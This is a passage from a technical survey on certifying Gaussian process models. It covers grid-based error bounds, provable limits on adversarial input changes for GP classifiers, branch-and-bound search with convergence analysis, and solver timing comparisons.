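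Lederer and colleagues use a grid to bound the error against the true function. They need only the number of grid points, so they don't have to evaluate the prediction at each one. They apply a Gaussian tail bound at each of M points and add up the probabilities of failure, which gives an error bound at those points of √(2 log(M/δ)) times the standard deviation, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Over a cube of side r in D dimensions, M is at most (1 + r/τ)ᴰ.

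In one of their simulations, with two inputs and 81 training points, τ was 10⁻⁸ and δ was 0.01. Their region fits in a square of side 10, so M is about 10¹⁸, but the multiplier is only 9.6, compared with 3.0 for a single point. With four inputs, each from −π to π, it is about 13. Such a fine grid also reduces the effect of poor constants. Their estimated limit on the slope of the true function was 10 to 100 times too large, but this had little effect on the result. *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) also combines a slope limit with a covering, to certify global optima.

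Certifying the range of the mean requires evaluating the GP at every grid point, whereas the probability argument depends only on the logarithm of the number of points. Suppose that ‖m‖ is 1.05, the lengthscales and signal variance are 1, and the region is a cube of side 0.5. Limiting the error between grid points to 0.01 requires every point in the region to be within about 0.0095 of a grid point. This takes 27 grid points with one input and 1,444 with two, but about 7 × 10⁸ with five and 2 × 10¹⁹ with ten.

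### Changing a few inputs anywhere in the domain

The kernel distance of a stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, so the norm limit is the same from any starting point. If inputs lie in the unit cube and an attacker changes q coordinates of one input, the mean moves by at most ‖m‖ σ_f √(2 − 2 exp(−q/(2ℓ²))). *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit of this kind that also uses the positions of the training inputs.

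Their two-class classifier passes a real-valued latent function through a logistic curve to get a class probability. The Laplace approximation replaces the latent function's exact posterior with a Gaussian centred at the posterior's peak, so the latent mean is again a weighted sum of kernel values. Smith and colleagues bound only this mean.

They argue that the result also covers predictions that include the variance, because variance moves a class probability towards one half. The argument holds for an attack that changes a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other, since the latent means must then be at least as extreme as they would be without the variance. The result does not limit every change in probability, because the variance can change while the mean stays the same.

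The method bounds the effect of changing one input j as follows.

1. The squared exponential kernel is a product over coordinates. Moving x_j therefore changes each term of the mean by a factor that depends on x_j, times a bump in the other coordinates.
2. For each training point, take the largest change that its x_j factor allows. The total change is then at most a weighted sum of bumps in D − 1 dimensions.
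3. Bound the peak of that sum with a grid. If all weights are positive and the grid spacing is h, the true peak is at most the largest grid value times exp(h² (D − 1)/(8ℓ²)). The worst case has every bump at one point, as far as possible from the grid.
4. If D is large, project the training points onto a few principal components first. Projection only brings points closer together, so the sum of positive bumps can only rise.

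Negative weights need a separate step before the grid search. Smith and colleagues pair each negative bump with a nearby positive one and replace the two with a single positive bump that is never below their sum.

Step 2 is loose because it uses a separate start and end of the move for each training point. With four well-separated bumps of height 1 in a row, the bound is 4, although no move can raise the mean by more than about 1. Cutting the range of x_j into slices tightens the bound, because the starts for all training points must then lie in the same slice, and so must the ends. With three slices, the bound for a move from the first slice to the last falls to about 1.5. The method must check every run of neighbouring slices, so the computation grows with the square of the number of slices.

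Each single-input bound holds from any starting point, so the bounds for several inputs can be added. Smith and colleagues compare the total with the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the latent mean at the training points. An attacker must change the latent mean by this much to turn one confident classification into the other.

| Data and model | Inputs | Gap to cross | Bound for one input | Inputs an attacker must change |
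|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clusters | 8 | 0.321 | 0.220 | at least 2 |
| Credit approval, 4 inducing points | 14 | 2.13 | 1.88 | at least 2 |
| Credit approval, 10 inducing points | 14 | 1.33 | 70.77 | at least 1 |
| Reduced digit images, squared exponential | 35 | 2.439 | 1.88 | at least 2 |
| Reduced digit images, exponential kernel | 35 | 3.182 | 5.744 | at least 1 |

Inducing points are a small set of inputs that stand in for the full training data. Adding more raised accuracy on the credit data only from 79% to 82% and made the bound useless. Smith and colleagues suggest that closely spaced points make the latent mean steeper as well as loosening the bound. They tested five million pairs of inputs and found that, with four or more inducing points, a single change was enough, which matched the proved number. The classifier itself was therefore vulnerable, although this does not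 show that 70.77 is close to the true maximum.

For the credit model with four inducing points, the proof that one change cannot suffice required slicing. One slice took 49 seconds and gave a bound of 2.48, which was above the gap and therefore too high for the proof. Six slices gave 2.08, which was low enough, and 100 slices gave 1.88 in 335 seconds.

On images of the digits 3 and 5 with 43 usable pixels, an attack on the GP classifier provably had to change at least three pixels, and the classifier was over 80% accurate. For logistic regression, the minimum was two pixels and accuracy was about 70%. On full-size images of 0 and 1, with 475 pixels, a GP classifier with a lengthscale of 10 had perfect test accuracy and a proved minimum of 76 pixels. On a spam filter with 57 inputs, neither classifier had a proved minimum above one input.

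Searches for actual attacks show how loose the bounds are. On the synthetic data, a brute-force search found a change of 0.144 from altering one input, compared with the bound of 0.220. For one classifier of zeros and ones, the proof showed that an attack must change at least three pixels, and an actual attack succeeded with five. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019, preprint) reports a test in which two of three inputs could change at once. The guarantee held narrowly, with a bound of 3.94 against a gap of 3.97, while the largest change in a million trials was 3.49.

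## Splitting the region until the bounds are tight

Most of the bounds in the previous sections approach the true values as the box shrinks. Splitting T into smaller boxes and bounding each one therefore gives a tighter bound than bounding T directly, and the smallest of the boxes' lower bounds is a lower bound for all of T. Branch and bound splits only the boxes that could still contain the extreme value, because splitting T finely everywhere would spend most of the computation on boxes that can't contain it.

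### The algorithm

Suppose we want the minimum of the posterior mean over T to within a tolerance ε. The algorithm keeps a list of boxes, each with a certified lower bound. It also tracks L, the smallest lower bound on the list, and U, the smallest value of the mean at any point evaluated so far.

1. Compute a lower bound on the mean over T and evaluate the mean at a point of T. These are the first L and U.
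2. If U − L ≤ ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the box with the smallest lower bound and split it in two.
4. Bound the mean over each half and evaluate it at a point in each half. Lower U if one of these values is smaller.
5. Discard every box whose lower bound is above U, update L, and go back to step 2.

In the two-point example with ε = 0.005, the tangent and chord bounds give a lower bound of 0.9332 over T = [0, 0.5]. The mean at x = 0 is 0.9414, so the gap is 0.0082. Splitting T at 0.25 gives a lower bound of 0.9390 on the left half and 1.0083 on the right half. The right half cannot contain the minimum, because its lower bound is above 0.9414. The gap is now 0.0024, which is less than ε, so the algorithm stops after bounding three boxes.

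To find a maximum, we apply the same steps to −m. For the variance, step 4 uses the bounds from the convex program or the eigenvector method.

The minimum over half of a box is never below the minimum over the whole box, so Patanè and colleagues let each half inherit the whole box's lower bound until they compute a better one. Their printed pseudocode, read literally, takes a box off the list before bounding it, puts back only its halves, and updates L from the boxes on the list. If a box's own gap is already below ε, the algorithm does not split it, so its bound drops out of L even if that box contains the minimum. An implementation has to keep the bounds of such boxes.

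### Stopping early and testing a threshold

The true minimum lies between L and U after every step, because the listed and discarded boxes together cover T and no discarded box can contain the minimum. A user can therefore stop early and still have a valid, though looser, certificate. For example, with constant kernel bounds, the certified range of the mean over T is [0.8725, 1.1031] before any split and [0.9234, 1.0851] after one.

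Many users need only the answer to a yes-or-no question, not the extreme value. Suppose the mean must stay within 0.1 of its value at x₀ = 0, so it must not exceed 1.0414. A box needs no more splitting once its upper bound is below 1.0414. With constant kernel bounds, this check takes 15 boxes, while finding the maximum to within 0.001 takes 51. The line bounds prove the requirement without any splitting.

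A false requirement can be even quicker to settle. If the mean had to stay within 0.09 of its value at x₀, evaluating it at x = 0.5 would give 1.0343 and refute the requirement. The algorithm is slow when the threshold is close to the true extreme. If the two are equal, it may never reach an answer, because no point refutes the requirement and slightly loose bounds never prove it.

For a model with several outputs, Patanè and colleagues compute the distance from each output's prediction at x₀ to its lower and upper bounds and keep the larger one. If the norm of these distances is at most δ, the model is δ-robust.

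### Why the algorithm finishes

Two conditions guarantee that the algorithm stops after finitely many steps. Patanè and colleagues and Franey and colleagues both take them from a 1991 paper on control theory by Balakrishnan, Boyd and Balemi:

- **Consistency.** On every box R inside T, the lower bound is at most the true minimum over R, and the upper bound is at least that minimum.
- **Uniform convergence.** For every ε > 0 there is a size r such that the upper and lower bounds differ by at most ε on every box whose diameter is at most r.

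These are enough to guarantee that the algorithm stops. Suppose it picks a box of diameter r or less. The box's lower bound is L, because the algorithm always picks the box with the smallest lower bound. The mean at the point evaluated in the box is at most L + ε, so U − L ≤ ε and the algorithm stops without splitting the box. It therefore splits only boxes with a diameter above r, and repeatedly halving the longest edge of T produces only finitely many of those.

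For the mean, consistency follows from the sign rule and from evaluating the true mean at a point inside the box. Uniform convergence holds because both bounds approach the mean's minimum over the box as the box shrinks. The mean is continuous, so its value at any point in a tiny box is close to that minimum. The lower bound approaches it too, because the squared distances in the box approach a single value and the lines that replace the kernel converge to the kernel.

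The variance bounds converge for similar reasons. As the box shrinks, the constraints of the upper-bound program tighten around the true kernel values. The lower bound also replaces squares with chords, and the resulting error vanishes as the ranges of the rotated kernel values narrow.

Some of the variance bounds that take less computation fail the second condition. The noise floor and the upper bound from one training input leave a positive gap no matter how small the box is. They can help discard large boxes, but an algorithm that relied on them alone might never stop.

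### How quickly the gap closes

How much each split helps depends on the bound. *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) defines a bound as having convergence order β if there is a constant K such that its gap on every box of width w is at most K w^β.

Constant kernel bounds have order one. In the two-point example, their certified range for the mean is 0.138 wider than the true range, and one split at the midpoint cuts this excess to 0.069. Line bounds have order two, because the error of a tangent or chord grows with the square of the width of the interval it covers. The same split cuts their excess from 0.0100 to 0.0029.

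Splitting T tightens the upper bound on the variance, as it does the line bounds. The convex program gives 0.138 over the whole of T, and 0.096 and 0.100 over its two halves, so the certified bound after the split is 0.100, the larger of the two. The true maximum is 0.0873, so the split reduces the gap from 0.051 to 0.013.

### The cluster problem

The convergence order matters most near the extremum. At a distance t from a smooth minimum, a function has risen by only about λt²/2, where λ is the curvature. The algorithm can discard a box only if this rise exceeds the gap in the box's bound.

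With a first-order bound, the gap on a box of width w is Kw, so boxes within about √(2Kw/λ) of the optimum cannot be discarded. As w shrinks, this distance shrinks more slowly than the boxes do, so more boxes fit inside it. Du and Kearfott named this the cluster problem in 1994. With a second-order bound, the gap is Kw², so the remaining boxes lie within w√(2K/λ) of the optimum, and their number stays the same as w shrinks.

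The two-point example shows the effect in the search for the maximum of the mean, which is at x = 0.5, where the slope is zero. The table gives the number of boxes the algorithm has to bound, assuming it has already evaluated the mean at x = 0.5.

| Tolerance ε | Constant bounds | Line bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 187 | 7 |

The number of boxes grows roughly as 1/√ε with constant bounds, whereas with line bounds each tenfold reduction in ε adds only three or four boxes. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) shows that, in general, the work is polynomial in 1/ε for methods of order one and proportional to log(1/ε) for methods of order two.

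The problem gets worse with more inputs. For n inputs and a first-order bound, Wechsung and colleagues estimate that about (1/ε)^(n/2) boxes remain around the minimum, so with six inputs a tenfold smaller tolerance means about a thousand times as many boxes. With a second-order bound, the number depends on K but not on ε. If K is at most λ/8, where λ is now the smallest curvature in any direction, a single box covers the critical area. If K is at most λ/4, the estimate is 1 + 2n boxes, and if K is above 9λ/4, the estimated number grows exponentially with n. These are worst-case estimates for a single minimum in the interior of the region and at the centre of its box. If the minimum is instead on a corner shared by several boxes, up to 2ⁿ boxes contain it.

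Large weights of opposite sign raise K. For the line bounds and a squared exponential kernel with unit lengthscale, K is about Σ_i |α_i| r_i² k_i / 8 on small boxes, where r_i is the distance to training input i and k_i is the kernel value. At x = 0.5 in the two-point example, K is 0.032 and the curvature λ is 0.78, so K is well below the threshold of λ/8. In the low-noise example with training inputs 0 and 0.1, the mean has its maximum near x = 0.65. There K is 0.73 and λ is 1.86, so K is about three times the threshold.

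This helps explain why two methods with the same order of convergence can perform so differently. *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017) notes that McCormick relaxations also have second-order convergence. Yet on a model of a chemical reaction with 78 training points, the method of Tang and colleagues reached the required gap with 110 boxes, while SCIP, a general-purpose solver, needed 66,222.

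Another remedy is to handle the area around the minimum in one step. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) describes exclusion regions, which are boxes around a known local minimum that provably contain no other solution. A similar approach works in the two-point example. A squared exponential bump is concave within one lengthscale of its centre, and every point of T is within one lengthscale of both training inputs, so both bumps are concave on T. Both weights are positive, so the mean is also concave on T, and a local search finds its global maximum there. With negative weights, this argument needs certified bounds on the second derivatives.

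### Choosing the box, the edge and the point

Boyd's lecture slides for a Stanford optimisation course recommend choosing the box with the smallest lower bound and halving it along its longest edge. Only splitting that box can raise L, since L is its lower bound. The slides also point out that discarding boxes saves memory but does not change which boxes the algorithm splits. A box whose lower bound exceeds U is never chosen for splitting.

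Tang et al. and Franey et al. follow the longest-edge rule. Patanè et al. instead split a randomly chosen coordinate at its midpoint. The convergence proof requires the diameter of the boxes to shrink, and a random rule could in principle keep halving the same edge, although the probability that it does so forever is zero.

Edge lengths should be measured in lengthscales, not raw units, when choosing the longest edge to split. Suppose one input is a temperature that ranges over 40 degrees with a lengthscale of 100, and another is a ratio that ranges over 0.5 with a lengthscale of 0.1. The temperature edge is longer in raw units, but it covers only 0.4 lengthscales while the ratio edge covers five, so splitting the temperature would hardly tighten the bounds.

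The choice of point in step 4 matters because a low U lets the algorithm discard boxes early. Patanè and colleagues evaluate the model at the four points that solve the bounding problems for the mean and variance, and keep the lowest value. Tang and colleagues run a local search on the true mean in each box. The search may get stuck in a poor local minimum, but any value it finds is a valid U.

Tang and colleagues also save work on the lower bounds by letting the solver stop sooner on boxes where the local search finds no value close to U. Such a box probably doesn't contain the minimum, and a rough bound is enough to discard it. Stopping early is sound as long as the algorithm uses the solver's proven lower bound and not the best solution it found.

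### Growth with the number of inputs

Halving every edge of a d-dimensional box produces 2ᵈ pieces. Cutting the gap by a factor of about 64 everywhere takes three rounds of halving with a second-order bound and six with a first-order bound.

| Inputs | Pieces, order two | Pieces, order one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 512 | 262,144 |
| 10 | about 10⁹ | about 10¹⁸ |

Discarding boxes usually avoids most of this work, but not always. Patanè and colleagues state that the worst-case running time is exponential in the number of dimensions of T, counting only the inputs that vary. In their tests on images, they let only selected patches of pixels change to keep the search manageable.

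### Searching for the next experiment

In their 1998 search for the largest expected improvement, Jones and colleagues bounded the mean with the parabola method. They bounded the standard error by maximising the variance over the kernel values r and the input x together. The logarithm of each kernel value is a sum of powers of the coordinate differences, so they replaced the logarithms and powers with tangents and chords, which left only linear constraints. They worried that the variance might not be concave in r, because their formula includes a term for the estimated mean. They therefore added α Σ_i (r_i − r_i^L)(r_i − r_i^U) to the negated variance, where r_i^L and r_i^U are the limits on r_i. The added term is never positive inside the limits, so the bound remains valid, and a large enough α makes the problem convex. The variance is concave in r even with the estimated-mean term, so α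 is zero in exact arithmetic. But the smallest eigenvalue of the relevant matrix is exactly zero, so rounding can make it slightly negative.

They also tried a parabola method for the variance, but it gave a much weaker bound, and they said they did not fully understand why. They reported that the speed of the whole search depends crucially on how tight the variance bound is.

The search was too slow to finish on a test function with six inputs. Jones and colleagues then kept only the best 50 boxes, allowed at most 500 iterations and improved the result with a local search. This version gave the same answers as the full algorithm on their problems with two and three inputs, but it can miss the true maximum because it drops boxes without proving that the maximum lies elsewhere. Recording the highest upper bound among the dropped boxes would keep the certificate valid, though perhaps loose.

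Even an exact maximum of the expected improvement does not certify that the experiments have found the function's minimum. Their algorithm stopped when the largest expected improvement fell below 1% of the best value so far. On a test function with three inputs, it stopped after 34 evaluations, with the best value still 1.7% from the true minimum. One reason they give is that expected improvement measures the gain from only the next experiment, which is less than the gain from all the remaining ones.

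To find a function's maximum and minimum together, Franey and colleagues add the two expected improvements. The sum still rises with the standard error. As the predicted mean increases, the sum falls until the mean is halfway between the smallest and largest outputs so far, then rises. To trace the contour where the function equals a, they drop an awkward integral from an earlier criterion. The resulting criterion depends on the standard error s and on t = (a − m)/s, where m is the predicted mean. It peaks at t = 0, where the predicted mean lies on the contour.

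Their printed upper bound for the contour criterion is the larger of its values at the two ends of the range of t. This is wrong when the range includes zero, as it does for every box that the predicted contour crosses. With their setting of α = 2, the criterion is 3.82 s² at t = 0 and 3.00 s² at t = ±1. For a box where t runs from −1 to 1, the printed bound is about a fifth too low, and the search could discard the most useful box. The lower bound for the combined criterion has the same kind of error when the range of the mean includes the halfway point. Both formulas are correct if they use the value at t = 0 or at the halfway point, respectively, whenever the range includes that point.

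Dropping the integral also moved the search closer to the contour. On a two-input test function, 55% of the 30 new experiments were near the contour, compared with 37% under the original criterion.

Franey and colleagues used sampled values instead of proven bounds, so their experiments test the search strategy and not a certified method. Their search and the genetic algorithm each had 500 evaluations of the criterion for two inputs and 3,000 for four. When tracing a contour with two inputs from ten initial experiments, their search reached an average criterion value of 29.8, and the genetic algorithm reached 18.1. With four inputs, the lead was small. For a contour, the values were 516 and 510, with standard errors of about 38.

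They also compared the methods over whole sequences of experiments, averaged over 100 initial designs. On one function with two inputs, branch and bound found the maximum after far fewer experiments, but the methods were about equally good at finding the minimum, where the function is almost flat. On a function with four inputs, only branch and bound got close to the maximum within 20 new experiments.

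*Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also found that the benefit depends on the problem. It used MAiNGO, a certified solver built on McCormick relaxations, to choose each new experiment by minimising the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This could take significantly fewer experiments than using randomised solvers when the multiple was well tuned and favoured promising areas over unexplored ones, and the initial data were varied. The best value found settled relatively quickly, but the certified lower bound did not.

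## Measured tightness and running time

The time a branch-and-bound search takes is the number of boxes it bounds multiplied by the time per box. The number of boxes depends mainly on the number of inputs and the tightness of the bounds, and the time per box mainly on the number of training points N. Tighter bounds usually take longer to compute but leave fewer boxes to process, so only timing experiments can show which bound makes the search faster.

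### The cost of one box

Cardelli and colleagues report that bounding the mean takes time proportional to N once the weights α are known. The constant depends on the kernel, and for the ReLU kernel it is the number of layers in the corresponding neural network. With 1,000 training points and ten inputs, adding up the parabolas takes roughly 10,000 elementary steps.

Bounding the variance takes far more computation. The upper bound of Patanè and colleagues is a quadratic program in d + 2N + Nd variables, which are the d coordinates of x, the N kernel values, the N squared distances and the Nd per-coordinate terms of those distances. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, that makes 12,010 variables. They estimate that solving the program takes about the cube of this number of steps, or 1.7 × 10¹². Fitting the GP takes on the order of N³, or 10⁹, steps and happens only once, whereas the search must solve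 a new program for every box.

The lower bound on the variance needs 2N + 1 linear programs, here 2,001, over the same variables. Patanè and colleagues cite a running time of n^2.5 log n for a linear program with n variables. By that estimate, the lower bound takes about 170 times as long to compute as the upper bound. A search that visits 1,000 boxes would solve 1,000 quadratic programs and two million linear ones.

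Cardelli and colleagues had used a smaller program for the upper bound, with only d + N + 1 variables: the coordinates of x, the N kernel values and one more kernel value for the fixed test input. This gives 1,011 variables instead of 12,010. For the squared exponential kernel, the smaller program gives an equally tight bound. The squared distances and their pieces only link each kernel value to x, and substituting the lines for the squared distance into the lines for the kernel gives the same link directly. In the two-point example, this substitution turned a tangent and a chord into r_1 ≥ 0.9981 − 0.2349 x. By the cubic formula, the smaller program needs about 1/1,700 of the computation, but the real reduction is probably smaller because each extra variable appears in only a few constraints and good solvers exploit that.

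| Bound for one box | Work | N = 1,000, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, lines in the squared distance | proportional to Nd | about 10⁴ steps |
| Variance from above, weights fixed at the centre | one matrix-vector product, N² | about 10⁶ |
| Variance from above, quadratic program in x and r | (d + N)³ | about 10⁹ |
| Variance from above, quadratic program with all variables | (d + 2N + Nd)³ | about 2 × 10¹² |
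| Variance from below, 2N + 1 linear programs with all variables | n^2.5 log n each | about 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The step counts leave out constant factors, so they rank the methods but do not predict running times. They explain why Patanè and colleagues expect robustness checks to run much faster for regression, which needs only the mean, than for classification.

### Fewer variables for the solver

Schweidtmann and colleagues measured how much faster a solver runs with their reduced-space formulation, whose only variables are the inputs, than with the full-space one. They minimised the posterior mean of a GP fitted to the peaks function, a smooth surface over the square [−3, 3]² with several local minima. They drew 50 training sets of each size from 10 to 500 points, in steps of 10, and fitted a GP with each of four kernels to every set. They then ran their own solver, MAiNGO, 90,000 times on the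 resulting 10,000 GPs. Each run had one processor core, a limit of 1,000 seconds and a tolerance of 0.001.

With the Matérn-5/2 kernel, the median running time grew with the number of training points N as N^1.16 in the reduced space and N^2.96 in the full space. The fitted reduced-space curve gives about 1.3 seconds for 250 training points and 2.9 seconds for 500. Schweidtmann and colleagues report a speed-up of 778 at 250 points. The fitted full-space curve gives about 1,300 seconds at that size, which exceeds the time limit, so the limit may have lowered the measured speed-up.

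Both formulations needed about the same number of boxes. The full-space runs were slower because each box took longer to process, and the difference increased with N. BARON, a commercial general-purpose solver, gained less from the reduced space, probably because it adds its own auxiliary variables for intermediate terms. Its subproblems therefore grow with N in either formulation.

The experiment also tested the effect of tight kernel bounds alone by running MAiNGO once with the exact kernel curve and its chord, and once with general-purpose McCormick rules. The tailored bounds cut the average time to 7.1% of the time with McCormick rules in the reduced space, and to 15.1% in the full space. They reduced the number of boxes, while the time per box hardly changed. The saving was about the same at every N.

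The near-linear growth in N on this problem does not necessarily hold for others. This problem has only two inputs, and its surface is smooth enough for a GP with long lengthscales to fit, so it has few bumps even within large boxes.

### A solver built for the posterior mean

Tang and colleagues tested their algorithm, PALM-Mean, on harder surfaces. Its lower bound is the mixed one described earlier, with chains of lines for terms that can reach 0.01 in the box and constants for the rest. The commercial solver Gurobi solves the resulting optimization problem for each box. An optional step before the search cuts the region into at most 500 boxes of similar proportions.

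The search stops when the gap between the best value found and the lower bound is at most 0.1, or when the relative gap is at most 1%. Schweidtmann and colleagues use a tighter tolerance of 0.001, so the two sets of running times are not comparable.

The comparison solvers were SCIP, MAiNGO and BARON, all with a guarantee for the exact mean. All the GPs used the squared exponential kernel, and runs on the synthetic problems were limited to 600 seconds each.

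- **EggHolder.** This is a very rugged function of two inputs. Tang and colleagues fitted GPs to 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 points, with ten repetitions of each. PALM-Mean solved every instance even on one core. SCIP solved nearly all of them up to 1,000 points, and its share dropped sharply at 1,500. MAiNGO fell behind at smaller sizes, and BARON failed once the training set was moderately large.
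- **Schwefel, six inputs.** With 40 repetitions per size, PALM-Mean on 16 cores solved nearly all instances up to 500 points and a large majority at 600. The other solvers' shares fell much faster.
- **Schwefel, 400 points.** As the number of inputs rose, PALM-Mean on 16 cores stayed the most reliable solver. On one core it remained competitive, but its lead shrank with more inputs.
- **Random functions.** The last synthetic test drew 100 functions from a GP, each with six to ten inputs and 200 to 600 training points, and fitted a second GP to each. Only SCIP remained as a competitor. PALM-Mean on 16 cores solved clearly more instances. On one core it ended at about the same share as SCIP, though it reached that share sooner.

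EggHolder and the peaks function both have two inputs, but MAiNGO handled 500 points in seconds on the peaks function and struggled on EggHolder despite a looser tolerance. The comparison is rough because the kernels and solver versions also differed. EggHolder's rugged surface may still explain part of the difference. A GP needs short lengthscales to follow such a surface, so a box of a given size contains more bumps, with weights of both signs, than it would on a smooth surface.

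Tang and colleagues give full figures for two further problems, which use laboratory data. The N-benzylation problem has four inputs and uses data from 78 experiments on a chemical reaction. Its objective is the predicted yield of the wanted product, minus 100 times the amount by which the predicted by-product exceeds 5. The second problem chooses four settings of an automated 3D printer using data from 100 experiments, with a time limit of 3,600 seconds.

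| Solver | Reaction: boxes | Reaction: seconds | Reaction: final gap | Printer: boxes | Printer: seconds | Printer: final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALM-Mean, 16 cores | 110 | 15.4 | 0.10 | 4,423 | 1,074 | 0.10 |
| PALM-Mean, 1 core | 110 | 33.5 | 0.10 | 3,163 | 3,600 (limit) | 0.19 |
| SCIP | 66,222 | 106.9 | 0.10 | 523,427 | 1,735 | 0.10 |
| MAiNGO | 609,292 | 600 (limit) | 3.52 | 945,300 | 3,600 (limit) | 6.64 |
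| BARON | 45,861 | 600 (limit) | 21.81 | 69,958 | 3,600 (limit) | 23.15 |

All the solvers found the same best values, −1.43 for the reaction and −1.60 for the printer, but their lower bounds differed. After ten minutes on the reaction, MAiNGO had proved only that the minimum is at least −4.95, and BARON only that it is at least −23.24. Even in the solved cases, the minimum is not known exactly. A gap of 0.10 means that the true minimum for the reaction lies between −1.53 and −1.43, an interval whose width is 7% of the best value's magnitude.

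On one core, PALM-Mean spent about 0.3 seconds on each box of the reaction problem, about 190 times as long as SCIP, which spent 0.0016 seconds. PALM-Mean was still faster overall because it needed about 600 times fewer boxes.

The other solvers ran on one core, so the fair comparison is with PALM-Mean on one core. In that setting, PALM-Mean was about three times as fast as SCIP on the reaction problem. But on the printer problem, SCIP finished in 29 minutes, while single-core PALM-Mean still had a gap of 0.19 after an hour. PALM-Mean now took longer on each box, over a second, and its advantage in the number of boxes had shrunk. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the programs for single boxes can remain slow to solve when many training points matter over large parts of the region or when the mean oscillates strongly.

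The penalty may also have made the reaction problem hard for its size. Wherever the by-product exceeds 5, the penalty multiplies any looseness in the bound on the by-product by 100, so a gap of 0.001 in that bound uses up the tolerance of 0.1.

### Problems that involve the variance

PALM-Mean bounds only the mean. Tang and colleagues leave the variance and confidence bounds to future work. They say that the same idea could extend to either, but that the double sum over products of kernel values could make the problem on each box much harder to solve. Solvers that handle the variance have had mixed results.

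Schweidtmann and colleagues used the same 78 experiments to search for a reaction setting with an impurity limit. No solver finished this search within 24 hours. The table gives the yield of the best setting found and the certified upper bound on the achievable yield.

| Formulation | Solver and kernel bounds | Boxes | Best yield found | Certified upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced space | MAiNGO, tailored | 1.6 million | 226.5 | 244.8 |
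| Reduced space | MAiNGO, general rules | 1.1 million | 226.5 | 573.2 |
| Reduced space | BARON | 7,927 | 226.5 | 56,394 |
| Full space | MAiNGO, tailored | 26,761 | none | 379.2 |
| Full space | MAiNGO, general rules | 20,795 | none | 1,704.1 |
| Full space | BARON | 219,239 | 226.5 | 53,775 |

The best of these certificates is still useful because it proves that no setting allowed by the constraint has a predicted yield more than about 8% above the one already found. The weakest certificates are also sound, but a limit of 56,394 on a yield near 226 is too loose to help an engineer.

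A second problem involving the GP variance was easy to solve. Schweidtmann and colleagues fitted a GP to 63 experiments on water-filtration membranes and searched for the recipe with the highest expected improvement. The recipe has three inputs, one of them a number of layers from 1 to 10. MAiNGO closed the gap to 0.002 in 405 seconds in the reduced space and 3,802 seconds in the full space. The chosen recipe had a predicted salt retention of 85.3, below the 96.1 of the best recipe in the data. The algorithm chose it because its large standard deviation, 14.8, left room for an improvement.

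*Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* picked each new experiment by using MAiNGO to minimise a confidence bound, the mean minus two standard deviations. The main test function has two inputs, and each Bayesian optimisation run began with only three data points. Even so, the study had to stop each MAiNGO run after 30 minutes. If the remaining relative gap was at least ten times the tolerance, it loosened the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.1 for later rounds. The study then treated the best point found as the global optimum. Random manual checks supported this assumption but did not prove it. For a stopped run, only the lower bound it had reached is certified.

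The looseness that caused the delay must come from the bounds on the mean and the standard deviation. The last step of the formula, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, adds none. It is linear in the two quantities, so its McCormick relaxations are exact, as Schweidtmann and colleagues note.

### What gradient attacks miss

All the timings so far come from regression. Patanè and colleagues tested their mean and variance bounds on classifiers, where the goal is to certify a class probability. They used four two-class problems: a synthetic one with two inputs, a spam filter, images of the digits 3 and 8, and images of shirts and T-shirts. Every classifier used a squared exponential kernel, and test accuracy was between 90% and 98%. Around each test point they took a box extending γ in each direction and ran branch and bound until the error was at most 0.01.

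The experiments used reduced versions of the problems. The spam filter kept 11 of the 57 inputs. The images were shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, and only pixels selected by a standard method for finding salient image features were allowed to vary. In the two images shown, the method selected 10 of the 196 pixels. Such a certificate covers every change of size up to γ to those ten pixels, but no change to any of the other 186.

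The experiment compared the certified range with a gradient attack, which moves the input by following the slope of the predicted mean. For one test point from each dataset, Patanè and colleagues widened the box step by step and checked whether it contained an input that the model assigns to the other class. The certified bounds eventually showed that such an input existed in all four cases. The attack failed to find one for the synthetic data and for the digit. It found one for the clothing image but underestimated how far the class probability could fall. The attack matched the bounds only on the spam filter, where the model is nearly linear around the test point.

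The attack fails in the synthetic case because the gradient at the chosen point points away from the class boundary, so the attack moves the input the wrong way however large the box is. A user who relied on the attack alone would have concluded that the model was robust there. Four test points are too few to show how often this happens, but one such failure is enough to show that an unsuccessful attack does not certify that the model is robust.

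The same linear assumption gave misleading results in LIME, which explains a classifier's predictions by fitting a simple linear model to its behaviour near an input. In LIME's fit to the synthetic problem, the probability of class 1 falls as the first input increases and rises as the second increases, but the opposite is true over a wider range. Patanè and colleagues compared the certified extremes when an input may only rise with those when it may only fall. This gave the right signs with γ = 2.0 and the same signs as LIME with a small γ.

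They also used the bounds to compare ways of fitting a classifier. For 50 test points from each dataset, they measured the gap between the certified lowest and highest class probabilities in the box, with γ = 0.1. A smaller gap means a more robust model. The exact posterior of a GP classifier has no closed form, so it must be approximated. Expectation propagation, which matches the approximation to the whole distribution, gave models about five times as robust as the Laplace approximation on the synthetic data and on the digits. The difference was smallest on the spam filter. Longer tuning of the hyperparameters also made the models more robust.

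Since each certified extreme can be off by 0.01, a measured distance can exceed the true one by up to 0.02. This error matters most for the images, where the distances are small because few pixels vary. Running time also rises steeply for more than two classes, because guaranteed convergence requires dividing the space of latent outputs into about (1/ε)^m cells for m classes, which is a million cells for three classes and ε = 0.01.

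### Sparse Gaussian processes

The cost per box depends on how many kernel values the prediction contains, so a model with fewer of them is faster to certify. A sparse GP summarises the N training points by the function's values at M inducing points u_1, …, u_M, with M much smaller than N. Its predictions keep the familiar form:

m̃(x) = Σ_j β_j k(x, u_j)

ṽ(x) = k(x, x) − k_uᵀ Q k_u

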